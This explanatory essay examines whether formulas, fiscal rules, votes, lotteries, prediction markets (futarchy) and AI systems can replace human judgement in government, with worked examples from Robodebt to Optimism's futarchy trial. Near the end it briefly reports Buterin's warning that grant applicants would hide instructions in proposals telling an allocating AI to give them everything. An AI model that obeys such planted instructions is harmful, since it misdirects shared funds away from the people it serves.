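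In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, recalls joking at a 1975 conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He called this Goodhart's law. The oil shock, property crash and other disturbances of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reportedly said that his bank had not left the monetary targets but that they had left it.

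Britain adopted a public target the following year. According to *The 1981 Budget*, the governor of the Bank of England urged Denis Healey, the chancellor, to adopt it, and the head of the Treasury, though sceptical, accepted it because it might reassure the markets. Officials still had to decide which measure of money to control, which the Bank's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* lists among the problems it had yet to work out.

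Margaret Thatcher's government relied on the target more heavily. It planned for broad money to grow by 7% to 11% in 1980–81, but it grew by well over 15%, partly because of an earlier attempt to control it. For much of the 1970s the Bank had penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and they had responded by arranging loans for customers in forms that didn't count as deposits. When the penalty ended in June 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books and the money figures jumped, though the economy was in a deep recession. Inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983 despite the missed targets. Nigel Lawson, a later chancellor, suspended the broad money target in 1985. In the United States, too, the link between money and spending became unreliable in the early 1980s.

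Most large central banks now target inflation itself, usually at 2%, and a committee adjusts a short-term interest rate to reach that target. New Zealand started this in 1990 and Britain followed in 1992. The committee uses judgement but checks it against formulas. The best known, John Taylor's from 1993, sets the interest rate at 2 + π + ½(π − 2) + ½y, where π is inflation and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. If inflation is 4% and output is at that level, the formula gives a rate of 7%. Nobody can observe the sustainable level directly, and Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the formula gives quite different rates when it uses the estimates available at the time rather than later revisions.

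The debate is now mostly about how far a committee should commit itself in advance. In 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to make up for periods of low inflation by aiming above 2% afterwards, which was a mild kind of rule. It dropped that promise in August 2025 and kept interest rate decisions with its committee. The European Central Bank reviewed its strategy the same summer and also left rates to its governing council's judgement.

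Bitcoin is probably the closest thing to Friedman's computer. Its software issues new coins on a fixed schedule, but demand varies so much that the price in dollars has more than halved several times. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, and in January 2025 its legislature stopped requiring businesses to accept it.

### Budgets

A fiscal rule limits how much a government may borrow, spend or owe. In 1992 the members of the European Union agreed that annual deficits should not exceed 3% of national income and total debt should not exceed 60%. The two limits are consistent if the economy grows by 5% a year in cash terms, because a steady 3% deficit then leads to a debt of roughly 3/5, or 60%, of national income. With 3% growth, the same deficit leads to a debt of about 100%. Guy Abeille, a former French finance ministry official, has said that he and a colleague came up with the 3%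 limit in 1981, in less than an hour, because President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule.

Fiscal rules depend on people to carry them out, whereas the seat formula takes effect automatically. In the EU, a country's ministers write its budget, statisticians measure the deficit, and other countries' ministers decide how to respond to a breach. The EU has never made a country pay a fine for running too large a deficit. In 2016 it found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action to correct their deficits, but it set their fines at zero.

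Wolf Heinrich Reuter's *National numerical fiscal rules* (2015) found that European governments kept to their own national rules in only about half of the years studied, though adopting a rule moved budgets closer to the limit. *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (2018), by Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues, combined 30 studies and also found that rules restrained budgets somewhat on average. The effect was weaker in studies that allowed for the possibility that careful governments are more likely to adopt rules.

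Some of the apparent restraint also comes from accounting. In 1997, the year used to decide which countries could join the euro, France Télécom paid the French state 37.5 billion francs to take on its staff's future pensions. France counted the payment, nearly 0.5% of national income, as revenue at once but did not count the pension promises as debt, and it reported a deficit of 3.0%.

Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff looked for such manoeuvres in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (2006). A government's debt should rise each year by the amount of its deficit, apart from an item called the stock-flow adjustment. This item covers legitimate changes, such as those caused by exchange rates, but also borrowing that the government has kept out of the deficit. If a country reports a deficit of 3% of national income and its debt rises by 5% of national income, the adjustment is 2%. Von Hagen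 and Wolff found that once the European rules were in force, governments used these adjustments to report smaller deficits, especially in bad economic times.

Greece was the worst case. In 2009 its government told the EU to expect a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year, and in October a newly elected government raised the figure to 12.5%. Later revisions took it above 15%.

A deficit rule can fail even when governments report accurate figures. Ireland and Spain both reported surpluses in 2007, well within the rule, while property booms were temporarily raising their tax revenue. In 2010 Ireland's deficit reached about 32% of national income, mostly because the state had to rescue the banks. The rule did not measure the risks that Irish taxpayers were carrying.

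Germany's constitution limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35% of national income, and the Constitutional Court has enforced that limit. In November 2023 the court struck down a plan to move 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. Sixteen months later parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending and allow a separate 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate projects. Whether the amendment was a sensible correction or a way around the limit depends on what one thinks the limit was for.

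### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme started in 2015, used income averages to calculate how much people on welfare had to repay. Unemployment benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office reported income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported earning.

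Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job, earns nothing for the other 13 and claims benefits only while out of work. Their income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| | Income in each fortnight out of work | Benefit due | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
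|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

The person correctly received A$6,500. Based on the average, they should have received A$650, so they get a letter saying they owe A$5,850. They reported all their income on time and owe nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But people often claim unemployment benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing, so the method was least accurate for the people it was used on.

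Officials had averaged incomes before, but they had usually asked employers for records when something didn't match. The new scheme left recipients to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and treated the average as correct if they didn't. This saved so much work that the government went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly accused between 2015 and 2019, and that some went without food or died by suicide. When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government had conceded in a November 2019 test case that it could not lawfully establish a debt from an average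 alone.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel" mechanism that was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention that the law would need to change. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* notes that the report also criticised officials for giving "little thought" to the effect on recipients. The failure was partly human, because people chose the average, ignored the advice against it and kept the scheme going for years while recipients complained.

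The government has refunded or cancelled the debts. It also paid about A$112 million to group members in 2022 under the first settlement. The Royal Commission's evidence then helped reopen the case, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is A$3,800 each. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, because somebody has to look at each case.

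Robodebt's mistakes were easy to prove once somebody checked, because the law defined the right answer for each fortnight and a payslip could show it. No document could similarly show that Rhode Island should have had one House seat instead of two in 2010. Money targets and deficit limits are also harder to judge than Robodebt, since nobody can look up the correct growth of money or the safe level of borrowing. Ireland was within its deficit limit in 2007, but only a banking crisis revealed that this gave little assurance that its finances were safe.

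## Can votes, lotteries or markets replace individual judgement?

Nobody has a formula for the right budget, so people have to judge what it should be. But a government can keep the result from depending on any particular person's judgement. It can count votes, make officials check one another, draw names by lot, or let people bet on what will happen.

### Majorities

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote among mediocre judges can be highly reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the assumptions. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly, and the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches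 1 as the group grows.

If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. The table shows the same calculation for larger groups. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time, independent errors | Each right 60% of the time, same misleading report | Each right 40% of the time, independent errors |
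|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 2% |

In the middle column, every voter reads the same ministry report. The report is sound three times in four, and each voter is then right with probability 0.7. Otherwise it is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.3. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority in a large electorate is now right only when the report is sound, so a million voters would do no better than 101.

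A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they still read the same newspapers and share a language and habits of thought. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for shared influences. In it, even an infinitely large group can be wrong, because its judgement is only about as reliable as the evidence its members have in common.

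When voters differ in ability, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. If an expert who is right 80% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and all three vote independently, the majority is right only 74% of the time. But the majority of 101 of these weaker colleagues, also voting independently, would be right much more often than the expert.

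### Two reviewers

Engineers can build a very reliable machine from unreliable parts if they use enough of them. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) doubts that this would work for government, because complete reliability would take infinitely many parts and people garble what they tell one another. The more practical question is how to connect a few fallible people.

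Sah draws on models developed with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. In a hierarchy, two reviewers must approve a proposal in turn. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it alone. Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. The hierarchy then approves 64% of good proposals (0.8²) and 9% of bad ones (0.3²), while the polyarchy approves 96% of good proposals (1 − 0.2²) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7²).

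| Approval needed | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 22% |

With two reviewers, either approval rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both to approve gives up 16% of the possible gains from good proposals and avoids 21% of the possible losses from bad ones. Letting either approve adds 16% of the gains and 21% of the losses. The looser rule is therefore better if the possible gains are more than 21/16, or about 1.3, times the possible losses, and the stricter rule is better if they are less. Three reviewers, with two needed to approve, make fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but they take more money and time.

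The second chamber that John Adams wanted, with its veto, is a hierarchy, and it stops good laws as well as bad ones. A federation in which any state may try a policy on its own is closer to a polyarchy. Sah thinks that polyarchy may be especially useful for unfamiliar ideas, because reviewers tend to reject even very good ones. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, now a classic, before one of them published it. Reviewers should also be stricter when they know that nobody will check after them, so the 80% and 30% would change if a government switched from one design to the other.

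Sah makes a related argument about how many people should share power. If 25 independent officials each control an equal part of a country's policy, average performance is the same as under one official drawn from the same pool, but its standard deviation is a fifth as large. A single ruler might turn out like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or like Idi Amin of Uganda. Han Fei accepted the risk of a monstrous ruler because such rulers are rare, but Sah points out that one bad dictator can damage a country enough to hold it back for many years afterwards.

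### Cycles and tactical votes

Condorcet's theorem covers choices between two options. With three, majority preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose three councillors rank three uses for a budget surplus.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Schools | Roads | Tax cut |
| Ben | Roads | Tax cut | Schools |
| Chloe | Tax cut | Schools | Roads |

Ana and Chloe prefer schools to roads, Ana and Ben prefer roads to a tax cut, and Ben and Chloe prefer a tax cut to schools. Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes, and the minutes will record only majority votes.

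In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings fully escapes this kind of trouble. Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, with a finite number of voters and at least three options. Three conditions seem reasonable:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on where they put a third.
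- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference.

No rule meets all three conditions, but this doesn't make elections meaningless or show that cycles are common. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets the conditions. Duncan Black, another economist, had already shown that majority cycles disappear when the options lie along a line, like speed limits, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use scores out of ten, because they use more than rankings. Using them requires a view on whether one voter's eight means the same as another's.

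Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related result about honest voting in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, where voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under such a rule, unless one voter dictates the winner, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. Suppose seven people each vote for one candidate, and ties go to the candidate whose name comes first alphabetically. Three vote for Ahmed and three for Baker. The seventh likes Castro best and Baker second. An honest vote for Castro would let Ahmed win the tie, so the seventh voter does better by voting for Baker, who then wins.

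The theorem only guarantees that such a situation exists. In a national election, a voter would rarely be in one and would need to know a lot about other people's votes to recognise it. Some narrower questions can also be settled by rules that give voters no reason to lie. If three councillors each name a speed limit and the middle figure wins, proposals of 30, 40 and 60 produce a limit of 40. The councillor who wants 60 gains nothing by asking for 100, because the middle figure would still be 40.

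Another option is to decide by lottery. If an official draws one ballot at random and its first choice wins, voters have no reason to lie about their preferences. But the whole decision then rests on one randomly chosen person's judgement, so supporters of lotteries usually prefer to draw a panel.

### Drawing lots

The Athenians filled most of their offices by lot, including the council of 500 that prepared business for the assembly, though they elected their generals. In the fourth century BCE they assigned jurors to courts on the morning of the trial, so a litigant couldn't know in advance which jurors to bribe. Choosing officials by lot also removes the campaign, and with it the donors, the party selectors and the promises candidates make to both.

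Lotteries also help when people differ in ability. If a committee recruits its best members first, each newcomer may lower its average ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, organisers can avoid this by drawing the whole panel anonymously from the same population, because a larger panel is then no worse on average than a smaller one. Larger panels are also less likely to leave out a minority group entirely. A group that makes up 10% of the population has no members on a random panel of 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹²), but on a panel of 99 only about 0.003% of the time.

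Modern panels are only partly random, because many people decline the invitation. Organisers usually choose among those who accept so that the panel matches the population in age, sex and region, but it still includes only people willing to give up their weekends.

Ireland set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, with 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge as chair. It recommended changing the constitution to let parliament legalise abortion, an issue politicians had found very difficult to settle, and 66% of voters approved this in a 2018 referendum. The citizens did not have to fund campaigns or worry about losing seats. But parliament chose the topics, and the organisers, with expert advisers, chose who would brief the members. In early 2018, after the abortion sessions, a recruiter for the polling company also filled seven places through personal contacts.

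Whoever writes the agenda keeps much of the power that the chair had over the three councillors. If the same misleading expert briefs a hundred citizens, they can all make the same mistake, like the voters who all read the same misleading report. Choosing the citizens at random doesn't prevent this. Voters also can't remove the panel's members, who never have to stand for election.

### Betting on policies

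Votes and lotteries give as much weight to people who know nothing about a subject as to those who know a lot. A betting market gives more weight to people who are willing to risk money on their opinion. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed using such markets to choose policies, and named the system futarchy. It would work like this:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and oversee its measurement afterwards.
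2. Somebody proposes a new policy, perhaps for a fee.
3. Two markets open in an asset that will pay W dollars. In one, the exchange cancels every trade unless the policy becomes law. In the other, it cancels every trade unless the status quo stays.
4. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law.
5. The exchange cancels the trades in the losing market. Once officials have measured W, it pays whoever owns the asset in the other one.

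Suppose the asset trades at 62 cents in the market for a new carbon tax and at 58 cents in the market for the status quo. If the tax passes, somebody who paid 62 cents makes 4 cents if W turns out to be 0.66 and loses 7 if it is 0.55. Somebody who paid 58 cents in the other market gets a refund. Because of the refunds, traders only need to consider what happens if their market's condition is met, so 62 cents is roughly their estimate of W given that the tax passes.

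In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues against simply putting experts in charge, because they might do what is good for themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market is open to anyone who thinks the price is wrong, and people who overrate their own knowledge eventually lose their money.

Markets forecast well. Hanson cites a comparison in which betting markets beat national polls 451 times out of 596 in predicting American presidential elections. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses a new study of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time, though forecasts in some important areas were systematically too high or too low. Individual forecasts can still be badly wrong. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera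 Naón, 2026) covers a Democratic primary in which traders gave Francesca Hong overwhelming odds and misread the race. We should expect a few misses like this, since events with 95% odds should fail to happen one time in twenty.

This record is only partly relevant to futarchy. An election forecast can be checked against the result, but nobody ever learns what W would have been under the rejected policy.

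### Does the price measure the effect of the policy?

The most serious technical objection is that traders estimate what will happen if a policy is adopted, which may differ from what the policy would cause. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives examples and credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with describing the general problem earlier. Suppose traders think a company's chief executive is slightly worse than the likely replacement. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates the chief executive enough to wreck the company out of spite. A dismissal would suggest that the rumour is true, so traders expect a low share price if the chief executive goes, even though they think the dismissal itself would raise it.

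Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically help. Dynomight imagines a market in two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips only the coin with the higher price, pays a dollar per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better bet if nobody learns anything more. But a trader who expects the truth about B to come out before the market closes will pay far more than 59 cents for it, because they will get a refund if B always lands tails and its price collapses, and a dollar if it always lands heads and is flipped.

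Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed the truth about B 24 hours before the close. Traders had bid B well above A, as Dynomight predicted, but the prices were right by the end. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the distortion arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price but before somebody decides. His remedies are to announce the decision time just beforehand and to let people with inside knowledge trade. Dynomight also described a version in which the market might close on any day without warning, so the bias could last until the end. Hanson accepts that it would, and suggests a separate market before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option.

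In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds a remedy that resembles a randomised trial. The government would randomly reject perhaps 5% of the proposals it was about to adopt. Traders betting on what happens if a popular proposal is rejected would then know that it had probably been rejected by chance, not because of bad news about it. This should correct the price for rejection, but the price for adoption could still be wrong, and the country would lose about one in twenty of the policies the market favoured.

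Hanson's replies seem fairly convincing if prices at a fixed time decide the matter automatically. They are weaker if officials treat the prices as advice, because officials usually know things that traders don't. Dynomight would still use such markets, but would treat their prices like any other correlation.

Traders' incentives are a separate problem. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that a fully informed trader can sometimes profit by getting the worse option chosen. Suppose policy A is worth 60 cents and trades at 60, while B is worth 50 and trades at 30. A trader who buys B only until its price reaches 50 earns nothing, because A still wins and the exchange cancels the trades in B. But a trader who keeps buying until B reaches 61 gets B adopted and, if the price rises steadily, pays an average of 45.5 cents for something worth 50.

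### What happened in the trials

Most of the recent trials come from cryptocurrency organisations, which often let token holders vote on how to spend shared funds. In spring 2025 Optimism, which supports a group of blockchain networks, compared futarchy with its usual grants council. It used each method to pick five projects for grants from the same 22 candidates. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets deposited with the projects on these networks.

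In the experiment described in Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, forecasters and a council each chose five projects, two of which were the same. Over 84 days, deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the forecasters' five than in the council's. Most of the difference came from a single project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters also chose the project that did worst. They predicted total growth of about $239 million for their five, which was roughly $200 million too high. They were using play money, so they risked none of their own by exaggerating. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters.

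One respondent who had taken part in the council's selection complained that they had little more than a list of names to go on, and suggested a random draw as a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* then examined whether the forecasters' grants had helped the projects. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical prices, but only the fifth got money, so projects just above and below the cutoff made a natural comparison. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for the projects' earlier growth. The trial therefore provides some evidence that forecasters can identify projects that will grow, but very little that they can tell which projects a grant would help.

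*Case Study* (Geer, 2025) describes the Uniswap Foundation's five-day, real-money market on four lending projects in July 2025. Forecasters estimated each project's deposits with and without a $100,000 grant, and the grant went to the project with the largest estimated difference. Twenty-nine people traded more than $70,000. The winner, Morpho, ended up with average deposits of $207 million, 11.8% more than expected. But nobody knows what Morpho's deposits would have been without the grant, so the result doesn't show whether the market estimated the grant's effect correctly. Geer also reports that insiders had more influence than the foundation had anticipated. This complicates the case for futarchy, because Hanson's remedy for hidden information is to let insiders trade.

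MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, uses futarchy to decide on its members' proposals. According to Blockworks, it opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market for each proposal, and the prices of the organisation's token in the two markets decide the result. GnosisDAO has approved a nine-month pilot in which the prices are only advisory. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways in which a proposer could push up the "pass" price without creating matching value for token holders. The remedies include having human reviewers screen proposals first, which brings back some of the judgement that the market was meant to replace.

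### Who chooses what to bet on?

Even with a perfect market, people would have to choose the welfare measure. One of Hanson's simpler suggestions is to add up the square roots of different groups' incomes and average the result over future years, with later years counting for less. If one region has an income of 100 and another has 25, ten more units raise the total by 0.49 in the richer region and 0.92 in the poorer one, so this measure favours the poor, unlike a plain total of incomes. Representatives would also have to decide how much to count leisure, the environment, foreigners, animals and people not yet born. Hanson also suggests that a government could placate groups powerful enough to overthrow it by giving more weight to the outcomes they like.

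In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle to ask citizens each year to rate, from 0 to 1, how well their lives have gone, and to add up the answers. People could exaggerate, and any measure that decides which laws pass gives somebody a reason to manipulate it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that in organisations that vote on each use of futarchy, a handful of people might settle the values built into a decision, even if the members formally approve it.

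Voting on values can also produce cycles. Hanson notes that democracies don't seem to cycle much in practice, but thinks this may be partly because voters are ignorant. If so, futarchy could make cycles worse by informing voters better. Three parties that disagreed about how to weigh growth, equality and the environment could end up in a cycle like that of the three councillors. Whoever set the order of the votes would then choose the measure, and speculators would look for policies that raised it.

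## What artificial decision-makers have been proposed or put in office?

Futarchy would still leave people to run the government from day to day, but some writers would hand much more of the work to a machine. *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (Bartlett, 2016) argues for this on the grounds that people have small memories, struggle with complex information, make frequent errors and must teach every generation the same things again. They also have vested interests, control their emotions poorly and enjoy political conflict. Most people can repeat back only five to nine unrelated items they have just heard, and Bartlett doubts that they can manage a world of 196 countries.

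Bartlett also points out that machines can share what they learn. When a driver causes a crash, few other drivers learn from it, but every self-driving car in a network could receive the same correction. If the correction were bad, all the cars could make the same mistake, like the voters who all read the same misleading report.

The list is better evidence that people govern badly than that a machine would govern well. Ministers don't have to run a country from memory, because they have files, computers and thousands of staff. Bartlett also deliberately sets aside the debate about what good government is, then compares governing with chess and go, where the rules define winning. AI has improved enormously since 2016, which strengthens the argument about ability but doesn't determine what a government should aim for. Bartlett expects government by AI to have unforeseen faults and wants to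 introduce it gradually. Bartlett also looks forward to the end of elections, with their expense and insults, but elections are one way a country chooses its aims, and Bartlett doesn't say who would choose them instead.

More specific proposals differ mainly in what people give the machine.

| What people provide | What the machine works out | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| An objective, such as higher incomes | The policy that scores best | The objective, its measurement and any limits |
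| A written code, such as procurement law | How the code applies to each case | What the code says and when to change it |
| Data on citizens' preferences | How each citizen would vote | What to vote on and how to count the votes |
| A job as adviser or auditor | Advice, forecasts and warnings | The decision itself |

### Maximising an objective

In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built the AI Economist, a very small simulated economy in which artificial workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. A program called the planner set income tax rates and shared out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learned by trial and error, each adapting to the other. The researchers told the planner to maximise total income multiplied by an index of equality, which is 0 if one worker has everything and 1 if all have the same.

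With two workers, the index is 1 minus the gap between their incomes as a share of the total. If they have 90 and 10, the index is 0.2 and the score is 100 × 0.2, or 20. If a tax discourages work and leaves them with 55 and 25, total income falls to 80, but the index rises to 0.625 and the score to 50. The planner would therefore choose the tax, while one designed to maximise total income would reject it.

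In this example the score is always twice the poorer worker's income, so the richer worker's income doesn't count at all. In larger groups, the richest worker's income doesn't count either. With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 4/3 if it goes to the second poorest, 2/3 if it goes to the third and nothing if it goes to the richest, provided it doesn't change their ranking. Some people would find this weighting fair and others absurd, but the phrase "income times equality" makes it hard to see that anyone has chosen it.

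The AI planner's taxes scored 16% higher than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. In tests with human players, the two tax systems produced a similar balance between equality and productivity.

In a 2022 experiment by Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind, four people with unequal numbers of coins chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. Players tried two rules and voted for one. The researchers trained an AI on simulated players to design a rule that would win these votes.

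Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while the other three have four each and contribute all four. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three simple rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

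The AI's rule was broadly like the third. It compensated players who had started with less and paid little to those who held back most of their coins. It won majorities against all three simple rules. The researchers told the AI to win votes, and the players' votes determined which rules did so. But when three of the four players are poorer, a rule that takes from the fourth has an advantage, so the vote doesn't show that the rule was fair to the richer player.

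In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues made the simulations richer by using language models with varied personal backgrounds as the workers, up to 100 at a time, and another language model as the planner. The planner's taxes again scored higher than Saez's on the researchers' measure of welfare. That year Koster's group published another experiment, in which an AI learned to allocate a shared resource so that players kept replenishing it. The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which was more popular with the players. Using AI to help find such rules may be better than putting it in charge, since a legislature can debate and amend a rule it understands.

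Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2025 that people set the goal and competing AI systems do the work. One application is dividing money among thousands of software projects according to how much each has contributed. Because no committee could compare them all carefully, anyone may enter a model that assigns every project a weight, and a human jury compares a small sample of projects. The weights from the models that best match the jury's comparisons then determine each project's share of the money.

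Suppose the jury says that project A contributed four times as much as project B. One way to score a model is to square the difference between the logarithm of its ratio and the logarithm of the jury's. A model that gives A three times B's weight has an error of (ln 4 − ln 3)², or about 0.08, and one that gives them equal weights has an error of (ln 4)², or about 1.92. Because the models' owners don't know which pairs the jury will check, they have a reason to get every pair right.

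The design avoids relying on a single AI, and people can replace a model that performs badly. Buterin warned that if one AI allocated the money, applicants would hide instructions in their proposals telling it to give them everything. But the jury's mistakes matter more than usual, because models are judged by how accurately they predict the jury's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Applying a written code

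The formulas that divide House seats or set interest rates need numbers as inputs. A language model can read a rule written in ordinary words, such as one requiring "reasonable effort", and suggest how it applies to a case. This makes it possible to automate decisions that used to need a clerk or, in the most ambitious proposals, a judge.

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make all his decisions. The chatbot was a version of ChatGPT that he had given the city's ordinances and other public documents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cut off access to the bot under its rules on political campaigning, but Miller found a way to continue. He got 327 votes, about 3% of the total. A city's ordinances don't determine whether it should build a library or a swimming pool, so the chatbot would have had to get its priorities from somewhere else. The episode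 also showed that a city relying on a commercial model would depend on what its supplier allows.

### Voting on a citizen's behalf

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and collective behaviour, suggested in 2018 that software could replace elected representatives. Each citizen would have a personal delegate that learned their views from information they chose to provide, such as surveys or reading habits. Citizens would choose among competing algorithms and could approve each vote themselves or let the delegate vote automatically. A legislature could then have one delegate for each citizen.

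Hidalgo and two colleagues tested part of the idea in 2024, using policy proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on some of the choices people made between proposals, then used the models to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone agreed with their preferred candidate on every proposal. Adding these predictions to a small random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's views than the sample alone.

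The remaining errors matter more if they favor one side. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill and every delegate has a 75% chance of voting as its owner would. Then about 51% of delegates vote for the bill (0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25), and it still passes. Now suppose delegates vote wrongly for 30% of the bill's supporters but only 20% of its opponents. They still vote correctly about 75% of the time, but only 46% vote for the bill (0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.2), and it fails. A popular algorithm could be biased this way without anyone intending it.

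Somebody also has to draft the bills that Hidalgo's delegates vote on, choose which ones reach a vote and decide their order. The delegates would replace representatives as voters more easily than as negotiators and writers of laws. A delegate could also try to vote as its owner would after learning more and thinking longer, but then it would need a standard for what counts as better thinking.

Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British Parliament in Brighton in 2024 as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes. Residents could discuss policies with an AI version of him, and other residents would rate the resulting proposals. Endacott promised to follow their ratings in Parliament if elected.

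### Advising and auditing

Ozzie Gooen's *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* proposes that AI systems advise leaders, check sensitive decisions and watch for misconduct, while people stay in charge. Gooen describes this as "augmenting" existing institutions and does not recommend replacing top executives with AI any time soon. For sensitive actions, an organisation could require approval from both a person and an AI, which would make it harder for either to act corruptly alone. As with Sah's two reviewers in sequence, requiring both approvals would also block some good decisions.

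Auditors also need oversight. Gooen thinks AI could partly solve this problem because people can test an AI thoroughly and monitor it constantly, which few officials would tolerate. An AI auditor could read a minister's private messages and report only serious misconduct. Human evaluators could test the auditor without seeing the messages.

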